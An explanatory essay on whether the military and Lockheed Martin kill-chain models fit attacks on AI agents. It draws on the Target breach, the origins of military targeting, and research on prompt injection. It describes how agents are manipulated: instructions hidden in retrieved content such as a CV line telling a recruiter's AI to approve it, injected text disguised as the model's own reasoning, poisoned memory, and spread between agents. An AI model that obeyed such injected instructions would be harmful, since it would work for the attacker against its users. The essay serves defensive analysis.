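# Does the military kill chain fit attacks on AI systems that learn and adapt?

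## What a kill chain is, and what it means to attack an AI agent

A kill chain is a model of an attack as an ordered series of stages, each of which must succeed for the attack to reach its goal. The phrase comes from the US military, whose targeting sequence is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess (F2T2EA). *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper by three analysts at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, brought the model to network defence. It splits a targeted computer intrusion into seven stages, from research on the victim to the theft or sabotage itself. The model appeals to defenders because, if every stage must succeed, blocking any one of them stops the attack.

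Security researchers have since drawn up kill chains for attacks on AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email, files, browsers or code. Agents are unusual targets because they take in text that strangers wrote, and what they do with it affects what they do next. It is an open question whether a kill chain designed for break-ins at companies still describes attacks on such a system. It helps to start with a break-in that the kill chain describes well.

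### The break-in at Target

In late 2013, thieves stole payment card data from Target, one of the largest American retailers. The Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) describes the theft stage by stage.

The attackers got into Target's network through Fazio Mechanical Services, a small Pennsylvania refrigeration contractor that had remote access for billing, contracts and project management. They may have found Fazio through web searches that turned up Target's pages for suppliers. At least two months before the theft, they sent Fazio emails carrying malware and stole its login for Target's network. They reportedly entered the network on November 12. Over the next two weeks they tested card-stealing malware on a small number of tills, and by November 30 they had installed it on most of Target's tills. The malware copied card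 data as it passed unencrypted through a till's memory. Other programs on Target's servers collected the data and, from December 2, sent it to machines outside the company. The attackers stole data from about 40 million card accounts and contact details for up to 70 million customers.

Each step of the attack depended on the one before it. The thieves couldn't have entered Target's network without the contractor's login, or taken the card data without a route out. The committee's staff therefore looked for points where a single measure might have stopped the attack, and found many. Fazio used a free anti-malware product that didn't scan in real time. Target rarely asked its low-level contractors for a second proof of identity at login. Its intrusion detection software raised urgent alerts each time the thieves installed their export programs, but the security team didn't act on them. Even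 at the last step, a list of approved upload destinations could have kept the data inside the network.

The staff worked from press reports and outside analyses before Target had finished its own forensic examination. They could not say how the thieves got from a billing portal to the tills, so their chain is missing a link in the middle. A sequence reconstructed afterwards tends to look tidier than the break-in did at the time, and much tidier than the alerts looked to whoever was on shift.

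### How an agent processes its input

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. The context window is the sequence of tokens it can take in at once. During a task, the model can use only what it learned in training and what is in that window.

An agent puts this predictor in a loop. Suppose someone asks an office assistant to find a time to meet a supplier. The software around the model first assembles the context: a system prompt, in which the developer describes the job and sets rules, then a description of the available tools, then the user's request. The model produces tokens that spell out a tool call, such as a search of the inbox. The software runs the search and adds the emails it found to the context. The model then reads the whole context again, including the emails, and produces the next step, which might be opening an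 attachment or writing to the calendar. The software adds the result of that step to the context too. The AI company Anthropic defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" in *Effective context engineering for AI agents*.

Much of what enters the context window comes from documents that the user never opened. In retrieval-augmented generation, a separate search system picks passages from a document store to match the user's query and adds them to the context. Agents also keep file paths, web links or stored queries, and load the contents themselves when a step requires them.

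The window is finite, so long tasks need memory outside it. Anthropic describes two common methods. In compaction, the model summarises a conversation that is nearing the limit, and the agent continues in a new window that starts from the summary. With note-taking, the agent writes to files outside the window and reads them back later, sometimes in another session. A lead agent can also give parts of a job to sub-agents, each with its own window. Each sub-agent returns a summary, so one agent's output becomes another's input.

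All of these routes put text into the agent's context, whether it comes from an email, a retrieved passage or a note from last week. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that tool outputs typically arrive with no explicit indication of how much to trust them.

### One stream for instructions and data

Older software has often failed to distinguish instructions from data, and engineers have often fixed this by separating the two. In the classic case, the telephone network carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) recounts that a 1980s signalling standard moved the commands to a separate channel, so callers could no longer operate the switch by whistling.

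Databases had a similar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects, say, a name, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the name separately, so that the database engine can't run it as a command whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against expecting the same fix for language models. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no internal distinction between data and instructions that an engineer could enforce.

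As a substitute, developers label the text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that special tags divide the stream into roles, such as system prompt, user, tool output and the model's own reasoning, each with its own intended level of authority. The model is supposed to put the system prompt above the user, and to treat tool output as information rather than as instructions. But the tags sit in the same stream as everything else, and the model only learns to follow them in training, with no mechanism like the database's to enforce them.

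Ye and colleagues then measured how strong the habit is. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell the roles apart from the model's internal activity. The passages were identical, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, it gave the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. With every tag removed, the figure was 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, which should have made all of it register as user text, the style of the text outweighed the tags, and the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

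Models mostly resist familiar attacks. When Ye and colleagues hid a standard injection in a web page that an agent had to summarise, it succeeded 0–2% of the time against all but one of the models they tested, and 26% of the time against the other. They suspect that models learn to recognise known attacks without learning to recognise where text comes from. Their next result supports this: when they styled the injected text like the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70% across all the models. David C concludes that prompt injection may never go away the way SQL injection largely has, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". (A confused deputy is a program that someone can trick into using its privileges on their behalf when they lack those privileges themselves.) This conclusion is about current models, and a different design could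 overturn it.

### The vocabulary of an attack

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input so that the model follows them. It is direct when the attacker is the user and types the instructions in. It is indirect when the instructions are in content the agent retrieves, in which case the user is usually the victim. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview.

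Jailbreaking means getting a model to do what its training or its developer's rules would have it refuse. People often use the term interchangeably with prompt injection, and even specialists differ in how they use the two. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) counts a jailbreak as something the system's own user does. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on prompts that behave like malware ("promptware"), allows a jailbreak to arrive inside an injected document. It separates the terms by function, which is more useful for agents. Injection gets the attacker's instructions into the context, and jailbreaking gets the model past a refusal. An injected request to forward an email may need no jailbreak, since forwarding email is part of the assistant's normal work.

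Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker controls some of the data the model learns from, and so shapes the model itself. NIST notes that this can happen in the initial training on internet text, and also in later training that teaches the model to follow instructions or corrects it using human ratings.

The remaining terms come from ordinary network intrusions and need some translation.

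The *Persistence* entry in MITRE D3FEND, a public catalogue of security terms, covers the ways an intruder keeps access through restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions. For an AI agent, persistence means the attacker's influence lasts beyond one session, for example in the agent's memory or document store.

Command and control is the channel an attacker uses to keep steering a system after compromising it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), a Lawfare essay with the same title as the promptware paper, describes the version for AI agents, in which the agent itself fetches new commands from the internet as it runs.

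The US cyber defence agency CISA describes lateral movement as entering and controlling further systems on a network. When the target is an AI agent, the attack spreads from the first compromised component to other components, users or systems. It can spread through an ordinary email that one assistant writes and another reads.

### Three senses in which an agent adapts

People say loosely that AI systems "learn" from what they read. An agent can change its behaviour in three ways, and an attacker leaves different traces depending on which one they exploit.

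Within a task, an agent adapts because its context changes. For example, it runs a command, reads the error message and tries a different command. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, don't change, so if the agent saves nothing, the adaptation is lost when the session ends.

An agent can carry information into later contexts through stored memory. Its weights still don't change, but its notes, files and document stores do, and the agent reads them in a later context. NIST points out that retrieval lets people change the information a system uses without retraining it. That is retrieval's main appeal, but it also means that anyone who can write to the store, including an attacker, can make such changes.

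In retraining, the developer trains the model further on new data, which changes its weights. This is slower and happens outside any conversation, but the change affects every agent that runs on the new version.

Chu sorts attacks by the delay between planting something and the harm it does, and the classes match these senses fairly well. Some attacks do harm within a single call to the model, so they need no adaptation. Others last for a session, wait in memory for a later session, or stay in the weights until something triggers them. The match is loose for the longest delays, where Chu also includes gradual drift that nobody planted.

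Even specialists confuse changes to an AI's context with changes to its weights. Schneier and colleagues write of injected instructions reaching "material incorporated into the AI's learning", but the injection they describe sits in a context window and changes no weights. The difference matters for cleanup because ending the session removes an attack that exists only in the context, but doesn't remove a poisoned note or fix a fault in the weights.

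### The question as three tests

The kill chain makes several claims about an attack at once, and they can fail separately. For agents, the question of fit comes down to these:

1. Must the stages come in order? Hutchins and colleagues use the order for detective work as well as for defence. An analyst who catches an intruder at one stage can assume that the earlier stages have already succeeded, and can work back through them. The model passes this test if the stages of an attack on an agent depend on each other in the same way. It fails if attackers can skip stages, swap them or go round them repeatedly.

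2. Does one block end the attack? In the 2011 paper "just one mitigation" breaks the chain. Its authors had stubborn attackers in mind, who try one intrusion after another, so the claim covers a single attempt. They add an argument about the long run, that each failure teaches the defender something and makes the next attempt more expensive. Both parts need checking for agents: whether a block reliably stops the attempt in front of it, and whether the attacker then pays anything to try again.

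3. Is there one intruder and one victim? The original model has a person at the far end with "hands on the keyboard" and a single organisation defending itself. Target already strained this a little, because the thieves had to break into Fazio first, and the Senate staff folded both break-ins into one chain. With agents the doubt goes further. If a compromised agent can compromise others, a defender has to know whether there is still one chain to break, or a new one starting at every agent it reaches.

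## From air force targeting to computer intrusions

The US Air Force drew up its kill chain to describe its own attacks, and wanted every stage to succeed. The wording grew out of an October 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that early in the next century it would be possible to locate and target "anything that moves on the surface of the Earth". The journalist John Tirpak recounts in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) that the line became an unofficial slogan, which later gained the words "engage" and "assess".

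The slogan suited the Air Force because its enemies had learned to hide. In the Kosovo campaign of 1999, Serb forces kept their tanks under trees when they weren't using them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain*. Marzolf's *Time-Critical Targeting* found that in both Kosovo and the 1991 Gulf War, the Air Force was too slow to strike a target that had just appeared before it hid again.

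Tirpak describes how the process worked over Kosovo. A U-2 reconnaissance plane on its way to one site could turn aside to photograph another. The images went to analysts in California, who forwarded them to an operations centre in Vicenza, Italy. Commanders there decided whether to strike and passed the details to aircraft already circling near the target. The whole process sometimes took as little as 12 minutes. General John Jumper, the head of Air Combat Command, wanted to cut that to "single-digit minutes".

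### The six steps

By 2007 the sequence was in doctrine for all the US armed services. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2007) applies it mainly to targets that turn up too late for the regular strike plan. A mobile missile launcher that drives out of a barn would be an example.

In the find step, a sensor picks up something that might be a target. Staff don't yet know how important or urgent it is, so they may pursue it, keep looking, hand it to the slower planning process or drop it. In the fix step, they point more sensors at it until they know what it is and have located it precisely enough for a weapon. They also estimate how long it will stay exposed. In the track step, they keep watching it until someone has determined what the strike did.

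The target step is mostly decision-making. Staff check that an attack would comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, choose a weapon, make sure friendly forces are out of the way and get approval. This can take a long time, so they may start before the earlier steps are complete. In the engage step, they send an order, which the crew has to receive and understand before carrying it out. Finally, they assess the result and, if necessary, recommend another strike. Assessment can also be laborious. Tirpak reports that after the Kosovo war, experts had to visit the sites to count the armoured vehicles NATO had destroyed, because some targets were decoys and the Serbs might have dragged wrecks away.

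The steps depend on each other, but the doctrine allows forces to carry them out "iteratively and in parallel". If they lose track of the launcher, they go back and fix its position again, and may have to find it again first.

Jumper used the sequence to identify what was slowing the Air Force down. He called engagement its "strong suit" and said it was working hardest on finding targets. He thought the service already had the tools it needed, but had to connect its sensors, automate the judgement of what they detected and cut the number of steps between a sighting and a strike. He complained that intelligence staff had focused too much on gathering images, when "no target ever died in the collection process".

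### Turning the chain round

Hutchins and colleagues at Lockheed Martin explain that the military process is a chain "because any one deficiency will interrupt the entire process". An air force therefore has reason to repair its own weakest step. The Lockheed analysts apply the same idea to computer defense. An intruder also needs every step to work, so a defender can look for the step that is easiest to disrupt.

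People trying to stop roadside bombs had already described an enemy's attack in this way. The National Research Council's *Countering the Threat of Improvised Explosive Devices* (2007) describes a "threat chain" in which attackers raise money, obtain materials, recruit people, build the bomb, choose a target, deliver the bomb, set it off and then publicise the attack. The Pentagon had put most of its effort into countering the bomb and the attack itself, which looked most like ordinary military operations. The council wanted more research on the organisation and resources behind them, and wrote that defenders would ideally be "squeezing the adversary at each stage".

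Hutchins and colleagues cite this chain as a precedent, alongside the US Army's model of how terrorists plan attacks and a method from crime prevention. They don't say which of these suggested the reversal, but the bomb chain is the closest match. They return to it at the end of their paper, suggesting that their research may overlap with work on countering such bombs.

The council thought that gaps in understanding and technology ruled out its ideal of putting pressure on every stage. Bomb-makers had typically adapted faster than their opponents could deploy a countermeasure, and countermeasures often only led them to switch devices or tactics. The council's committee also knew of no published scientific evaluation of whether any bomb countermeasure worked. The Lockheed argument depends on the reverse pattern, with defenders gaining the advantage by deploying countermeasures faster than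 intruders change their methods. Staying ahead may well be easier on a company's network, where a defender can block an address on every machine at once, but the roadside-bomb precedent provides no evidence for it.

The intrusion kill chain also dropped the attacker's own feedback. F2T2EA ends with an assessment that can lead to another strike, and the bomb chain, as reproduced in a 2008 National Academies workshop report, has a stage called "observe and evaluate". The intrusion kill chain ends when the intruders act on their objectives, and none of its seven stages covers checking what happened and trying again. Hutchins and colleagues write that intruders adjust their operations according to the success or failure of each attempt, but they treat each attempt as a new chain, so the learning happens between chains. This works reasonably well for a group that sends one malicious email in March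 and a better one in June, but less well for an AI agent, which reads the result of each action before choosing the next.

The defensive half of the model comes from a separate military source, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-13* (2006), the manual on information operations. These operations influence or disrupt an enemy's information and decisions while protecting one's own. The manual lists eleven things a commander can do with them: destroy, disrupt, degrade, deny, deceive, exploit, influence, protect, detect, restore and respond. Hutchins and colleagues kept six (detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy) as the columns of a table whose rows are the stages of an intrusion. The cells hold the tools or practices a defender could use at each stage.

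The table's column for "destroy" is empty, which isn't surprising, since a company has few lawful ways to destroy an intruder's equipment. Leaving out "restore" affects the model more. In the manual, "restore" means returning information and systems to their original state, so without it the table has no column for cleaning up after a successful intrusion. This fits the paper's aim of moving defence to the stages before a compromise, but a defender who expects some attacks to succeed will need that column.

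### A model for the targets of spies

The paper is for organisations facing what Hutchins and colleagues call an "advanced persistent threat", meaning well-funded, trained groups that spend years stealing sensitive economic, commercial or national security information. Their examples include targeted emails carrying malware, which British and American authorities issued alerts about in 2005, and the reported theft of rocket designs from NASA. These groups direct their intrusions by hand and come back, reusing tools and infrastructure because replacing everything each time would cost too much. A defender who has seen one intrusion can therefore look for the same tools and infrastructure in later ones.

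Hutchins and colleagues treat self-propagating code as an earlier threat that better anti-virus software had significantly reduced. They complained that most organisations still relied on defences designed for viruses and worms, and that these did little against a patient human intruder. So the model has no stage for self-copying. It mentions spread to other machines only under the last stage, as something an intruder might do after getting control. This was a sensible choice for espionage in 2011, but it means that they did not design the model for worms, whether those spread between computers or between AI agents.

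A year earlier, the security company Mandiant had published its own account of these spies, *M-Trends* (2010), which also has seven steps: doing reconnaissance, breaking in, setting up a backdoor, stealing credentials, installing various utilities, a combined step of spreading through the network and taking data, and maintaining persistence. Mandiant drew the steps as a cycle. Five of the seven come after the break-in, when the intruders used stolen logins to reach an average of about 40 systems on a victim's network. They took data, checked that their malware still worked and took more. When they noticed the victim trying to remove them, they set up additional footholds and improved the malware.

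Hutchins and colleagues objected that Mandiant's model was based on what happens after a compromise and didn't match its steps to defensive actions. The two models probably differ because Mandiant's investigators typically came in after a break-in, while the Lockheed team watched malicious emails arrive at its own company.

Mandiant reported that every intrusion it had investigated followed the cycle. The claim was based on hundreds of cases, but outsiders couldn't check it because the company had removed details to protect its clients. An investigator of break-ins also sees few of the attempts that failed, and so learns little about which obstacles stop an intruder. Mandiant now belongs to Google, and Google Cloud's *Targeted attack life cycle*, which presents the current version of the model, warns that some attacks don't follow the exact flow.

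### The Senate's reading of the Target breach

In a 2014 analysis of the Target theft, Senate Commerce Committee staff described the intrusion kill chain as "widely used" by security professionals in government and business, but gave no figures.

Target's attackers were thieves, and may have been fairly ordinary ones. The malware they adapted for Target's tills sold on criminal forums for between $1,800 and $2,300. A director at the security company McAfee called it "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", although a Homeland Security official called it "incredibly sophisticated". Either way, within three years people were applying a model of long-running espionage to a card theft.

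The kill chain didn't fit the theft very neatly. There were two victims, Target and its refrigeration contractor Fazio, and the staff's stages move between them. The attackers prepared their malicious email for Fazio and delivered it there, but the exploitation stage takes place on Target's tills and servers. Under installation, the staff return to the attackers' continued access to Fazio, then describe how they moved through Target. The staff put the copying of card data under exploitation, although that data was what the thieves had come for.

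The alerts from Target's detection software are even harder to place. The staff discuss them under exploitation and again under the last stage, where they add that acting on the information would have helped especially at delivery. If careful analysts can put the same warning at three points in the sequence, the order of the stages depends partly on who is describing the attack. This weakens the idea that an analyst can infer from an alert's stage what must already have happened. The analysis is still useful as a list of missed chances, and most of its recommendations would hold if the headings were rearranged.

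Even a correctly placed alert can seem unimportant. The software gave the malware the generic name "malware.binary", and the staff accept that a team used to frequent alerts might have taken this one for a false alarm.

### The military loosens its own chain

The military had made its kill chain much faster well before Lockheed Martin borrowed the idea. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives an example from the invasion of Iraq. At about 2 p.m. on April 7, 2003, someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Commanders rerouted a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. its bombs had left a large crater there. Saddam survived, and American troops captured him that December. Speed in the later steps can't make up for a sighting that is wrong or out of date.

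Benitez, an Air Force officer who flew in F-15E strike aircraft, argued that technology had blurred the six steps. An armed drone with the right support and authority can perform all of them. In other cases, several aircraft work on different steps at once, each with part of the information. He said Air Force doctrine acknowledged that forces often performed the steps out of order.

Long-range weapons made this more obvious. By his figures, a cruise missile flying at the speed of sound takes about 20 minutes to cover 200 miles, so the flight alone exceeds Jumper's goal of single-digit minutes. Operators can also redirect some missiles in flight, so targeting may continue after the engagement has begun.

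He proposed five steps instead: find, fix, fire, finish and feedback. He dropped the track step because forces that have fixed a target are in effect already tracking it. He also dropped the target step because he saw it as largely a matter of getting approval, which depends on rules set outside the process. He split the engage step into "fire", which means releasing the weapon, and "finish", which means striking the target.

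In Benitez's scheme, the "fire" step can move. An ordinary bomb is released after the target has been fixed. A partly autonomous missile can be launched once other sensors have found the target, and fix its position on the way. A fully autonomous weapon could be launched before the target has been found. The other four steps must keep their order, because a weapon can't hit a target that no person or sensor has located. The scheme is useful because it separates the order that the task requires from the order that came from 1990s equipment. Any kill chain for AI agents can be examined in the same way, to see which stages need the earlier ones and which just usually come later.

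The scheme was one officer's proposal, and it did not replace the official sequence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), a later edition of the targeting manual, still includes find, fix, track, target and engage. American special operations forces, however, had for years used a sequence that continues after the strike into exploiting, analysing and sharing intelligence. In a reservation to NATO's (2016) targeting doctrine, Italy cites a version of F2T2EA with an added "exploit" step.

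A bigger change came from considering an enemy who could fight back against the chain. Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, an American think tank on air and space power, said that China had studied the US kill chain since the 1991 Gulf War and worked on ways to block it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Her study, *Scale, Scope, Speed, Survivability* (2023), describes a Chinese strategy called "system destruction", in which Chinese forces would jam communications, attack sensors and weapons, and push American forces too far away to find and strike targets for themselves. Network defenders also use the kill chain to block an attacker's steps, but with tools such as email filters instead of missiles and jammers.

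Penney's answer was to stop relying on single chains. Slides for the study, from the Mitchell Institute (2023), show a networked family of systems in which different sensors and weapons can complete the sequence, an arrangement military planners often call a kill web. If an enemy destroys one radar, another sensor may be able to supply the target's position to the same aircraft. But each target needs particular kinds of information, and according to the slides, sensors and datalinks aren't interchangeable, so a web can have fewer spare routes than its diagram suggests. The study is an argument about a war that hasn't happened, from an institute that favours investment in air power, so it's evidence of how planners think rather than of what would work.

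Still, their reasoning shows that the intrusion kill chain assumes an attacker has only one route, so that one block stops the attack. An attacker with several routes can lose one and continue. Computer intruders were building in spare routes years before Penney's diagrams. The groups that Mandiant investigated installed multiple backdoors with different configurations, so finding one of them didn't get the intruders out.

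### What the military words bring with them

Security scholars have studied the effects of describing computer networks in the language of war. In *Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security*, Betz and Stevens (2013) define an analogy as a device that carries meaning from one subject to another, and they warn that the language of cyber security can mislead people. One of their examples is comparing possible cyber attacks to Pearl Harbor or September 11, which makes a call for action sound more urgent and can inflate the threat.

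Other metaphors are harder to notice. Branch (2020), in *What's in a Name?*, examines how the US military came to treat the Internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and outer space. He calls this a foundational metaphor, meaning one that the choice of a label implies. "Kill chain" seems to work in much the same way. The name implies that an intrusion resembles an air strike and that it has links a defender can break, so people who use the phrase don't have to argue for either claim.

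This scholarship is about language and policy. Branch traces words through military doctrine, and neither he nor Betz and Stevens show that security teams defend their networks any worse when they think in kill chains. Their warning is a reason to check which assumptions came with the phrase, and some are easy to identify. The military model assumes an adversary with a purpose and a process, so it directs attention to the adversary. Hutchins and colleagues wanted this focus because they thought conventional defence concentrated too much on vulnerabilities, and they rejected the assumption that a compromise always comes from a fixable flaw.

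Studying an attacker's habits makes sense against spies who can find a new flaw whenever an old one is fixed. The case for it is weaker when the main problem is the design of the system under attack. A language model that can't reliably separate instructions from data has that weakness whoever attacks it, and studying one group's habits won't remove it.

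## How the intrusion kill chain is supposed to help a defender

Most of the 2011 paper describes a method for studying an intruder's habits. Hutchins and colleagues want analysts to examine all attempted intrusions stage by stage, even those that failed, and to use what they learn to stop the same group's next attempt.

### Seven stages and the defences at each

Here is a selection from the paper's matrix of stages and defences:

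| Stage | What the intruder does | Some defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses targets and researches them, for example in conference proceedings and mailing lists | Website traffic analysis, firewall rules |
| Weaponisation | Packs a remote-access program and an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) into a file such as a PDF | Network intrusion detection |
| Delivery | Sends the file, most often by email, website or USB stick | Vigilant users, web filters, anti-virus scanning |
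| Exploitation | Gets the code to run, through a software flaw or by fooling the user | Patches, memory protection |
| Installation | Puts a backdoor on the machine to keep access | Anti-virus software, confining programs to part of the system |
| Command and control | Uses the backdoor's connection to an outside server to steer the machine by hand | Blocking, slowing or redirecting the connection |
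| Actions on objectives | Steals or damages data, or moves on to other machines | Audit logs, decoy systems |

At the exploitation stage, for example, monitoring software can detect an exploit, a patch denies it by removing the flaw, and memory protection can disrupt it after it starts. An empty cell in the full matrix shows a defender where to consider spending money.

Covering many stages helps a defender because intruders rarely change everything at once. Security companies advertise protection against zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Hutchins and colleagues call this focus "myopic". A zero-day gets an intruder through one stage, but the defender can still stop the attack by recognising the email that carries the exploit or the server that the backdoor contacts.

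The matrix shows which defences exist, but not how often they work. A vigilant user is entered in a cell just as a patch is, even though the patch fixes a flaw permanently, while the user has to notice something odd every time.

### Three kinds of indicator

The method works from indicators, which the paper defines as any information that objectively describes an intrusion. Atomic indicators are single facts, such as an email address or an IP address (the numerical address of a machine on the internet). Analysts derive computed indicators from the data in an incident. A common one is a file hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents.

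Behavioural indicators combine the other kinds of indicator to describe how an intruder works. Michael Cloppert, one of the paper's authors, gave an invented example in *Security Intelligence*, a post for the security training organisation SANS. A group relays its email through one particular country and sends sales staff infected Word documents about their benefits. The documents install a backdoor that contacts a known address.

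When analysts find an indicator, they set the company's detection tools to look for it. A match leads to another investigation, which often turns up more indicators. Unreliable indicators go through this cycle as easily as reliable ones. An attack may come through a legitimate site, for example, so analysts need to check past traffic before they treat the site's address as hostile.

Cloppert most values indicators that an intruder would find hard to change. Anyone can forge a new sender address at will. Finding another open mail relay, a server that forwards email for strangers, takes more effort, although Cloppert admits that even this is fairly easy.

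### Working backwards and forwards

Most alarms reveal a single stage of an attack. If a backdoor sets off the alarm by contacting its server, the analyst works back to find how the backdoor got in, so the company can block that route next time. If the records run out before the analyst reaches the start of the attack, the company learns which logs or tools it needs.

*Security intrusions as mechanisms* (2017), a post on the security research blog Bentham's Gaze, compares this to how scientists work out a mechanism. The investigator starts with a general outline and fills in the details. "Delivery" might become "a web page that infects its visitors", and then a specific page and script. At each step, the outline suggests what to look for next. The post argues that good investigators already work this way and that describing the process would make it easier to teach. That seems plausible,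 and the kill chain could have this benefit even if blocking one stage didn't reliably stop an attack.

Analysts also work forwards from attempts that failed, which the paper calls synthesis. Suppose a filter blocks an email because it recognises the sender. The attachment may contain a new exploit, and the intruder could send it again from another address. The analyst therefore takes the attachment apart to find out what it would have done.

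The paper illustrates this with attempts spread over seven months. In December, the defenders block an email and discover a zero-day exploit in it. In March, the intruder reuses the exploit but changes the packaging and delivery. This gets the email past the defences that worked in December, but a defence at another stage stops it. By June, the defenders have protection at every stage from weaponisation to command and control.

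The research organisation MITRE (2012) described much the same approach, in which the stages before the exploit give defenders a chance to act before an intruder has a foothold. MITRE also described what defenders should do after that point, including protecting the systems that their organisation's mission depends on.

### Linking intrusions into campaigns

Muller (2024), in *Cybersecurity in practice*, describes how computer emergency teams used to publish an attack's signature for everyone to block, with little understanding of the attack's origin or purpose. The Lockheed analysts wanted to know which intrusions were linked. They called a set of linked attempts a campaign and gave priority to the indicators that recurred most consistently across it.

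In SANS's *Security Intelligence Defining APT Campaigns*, Cloppert says there is no fixed threshold for linking intrusions. His team took it as a good sign of a link when three or more attempts shared traits that were fairly unusual, hard to change and spread over several stages of the kill chain. The main test was whether those traits predicted later intrusions.

The analysts didn't need to know who the intruders were. Cloppert compares profiling them to following someone's shadow until you can pick it out of a crowd. It doesn't matter whether the same person is behind each attempt, as long as the profile helps detect the next one. Profiles do go out of date. Some groups used the same delivery and control servers for years, while others began to vary their delivery but kept their choice of targets and their packaging.

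### Three emails in March 2009

The paper's case study is a set of three malicious emails to Lockheed Martin staff. The first was sent on March 3, 2009, to five people who had all received similar emails before. The sender posed as a real employee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The attached PDF exploited a flaw in Adobe's software that Adobe had documented on February 19 but didn't patch until March 10.

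The PDF contained a backdoor installer, hidden with very simple encryption, and a harmless document for the victim to read. This document was identical to one on the institute's website, so the analysts could tell that the intruders had searched the site for bait. The company's defences stopped the attempt before the intruders could use the backdoor.

The second email arrived the next day from the same address. It went to new recipients and used a missile defence conference as the new bait, and the sender had connected to the webmail service from a different IP address. But the exploit, the encryption key and the backdoor were the same. The analysts linked the two emails and used the repeated details to block the second.

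The third email came on March 23 and looked very different, with a new sender, new recipients, no message and the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup". The attachment was a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to both Microsoft and the defenders. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and issued a patch on May 12.

The intruders had changed the exploit but reused much of the rest. They connected to the webmail service from the same IP address as on March 4. They used the same encryption method with a new key, and the same backdoor, which contacted the same server. The analysts stopped the email at delivery. The paper doesn't say which match led them to it, but the IP address is a likely candidate, because it was visible before anyone opened the file. That address had first appeared in the second email, so studying an attempt they had already blocked probably helped them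 catch the third.

The case shows that a defender can stop an unknown exploit without recognising it, if the intruder reuses something else. It can't show how often this happens, because Lockheed's own team chose the case and could only include emails it had detected. If the group also sent a fourth email in which everything was new, the team might never have detected it, and the paper would then have left it out.

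The paper also has no comparison group, such as a similar company that received the same emails and relied on ordinary filters. It does not explain how the team spotted the first email, although the rest of the case depends on that. Cloppert's test of whether indicators predict later intrusions could have produced figures for hits, false alarms and misses discovered later, but the paper gives none. It concludes that the attackers would have to avoid every known indicator to succeed from then on, but does not report what they did next.

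### The arithmetic of a single attempt

The paper contains no formula for an intruder's chances, but its central claim implies one. If the defender blocks stage *i* with probability *b<sub>i</sub>*, the intruder gets through that stage with probability 1 − *b<sub>i</sub>*. An intruder who needs all seven stages succeeds with probability

*P* = (1 − *b*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *b*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − *b*<sub>7</sub>).

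Suppose the defence at each of the seven stages blocks only 30% of the attempts that reach it. Then *P* is 0.7⁷, or about 8.2%. Together, the seven defences stop almost 92% of attempts, which is why a long chain looks promising to a defender.

The result depends on what the 30% measures. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which uses a similar product in a model of cyber risk, defines the chance of passing each stage given that the attack has passed all the earlier ones. Multiplying those chances gives the exact chance of passing every stage. But a defender who tests each stage separately, against a typical mix of attacks, gets different figures, and multiplying them can be badly misleading.

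Suppose half of all attempts use familiar tools and half use unfamiliar ones, and each stage blocks 50% of the familiar attempts but only 10% of the unfamiliar ones. Tested separately on this mix, each stage still blocks 30% of attempts. But about 48% of the unfamiliar attempts get through all seven stages, compared with under 1% of the familiar ones. Overall, about 24% succeed, roughly three times as many as the simple calculation predicts. The earlier stages block most of the familiar attempts, so 97% of the attempts that reach the last stage are unfamiliar, and that stage blocks only about 11% of them all.

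*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) gives the probability that two detectors both miss an attack as the product of their individual miss rates plus a covariance, which measures how far they tend to miss the same attacks. The covariance can be positive even if neither detector affects the other, because some attacks are harder for both to detect. It can also be negative if each detector is strong where the other is weak, in which case both miss an attack less often than if their misses were independent.

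Real security products tend to miss the same exploits. Frei (2013), in *Correlation Of Detection Failures*, analysed tests of firewalls, intrusion prevention systems and anti-virus products by the testing company NSS Labs. Of 606 pairs of products, 554 missed more exploits together than multiplying their individual failure rates would predict, by a factor of 6.1 on average. In one test of nine firewalls, the same calculation predicted that no exploit would get past more than three of them, but eight exploits got past all nine. Frei attributes this to most vendors relying on the same sources of threat information.

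In the tests of network devices, adding a second device still cut the average miss rate from 5.8% to 0.8%. Many of the pairs did much the same job, so Frei's figures may exaggerate the problem for defences as different as a patch and an audit log.

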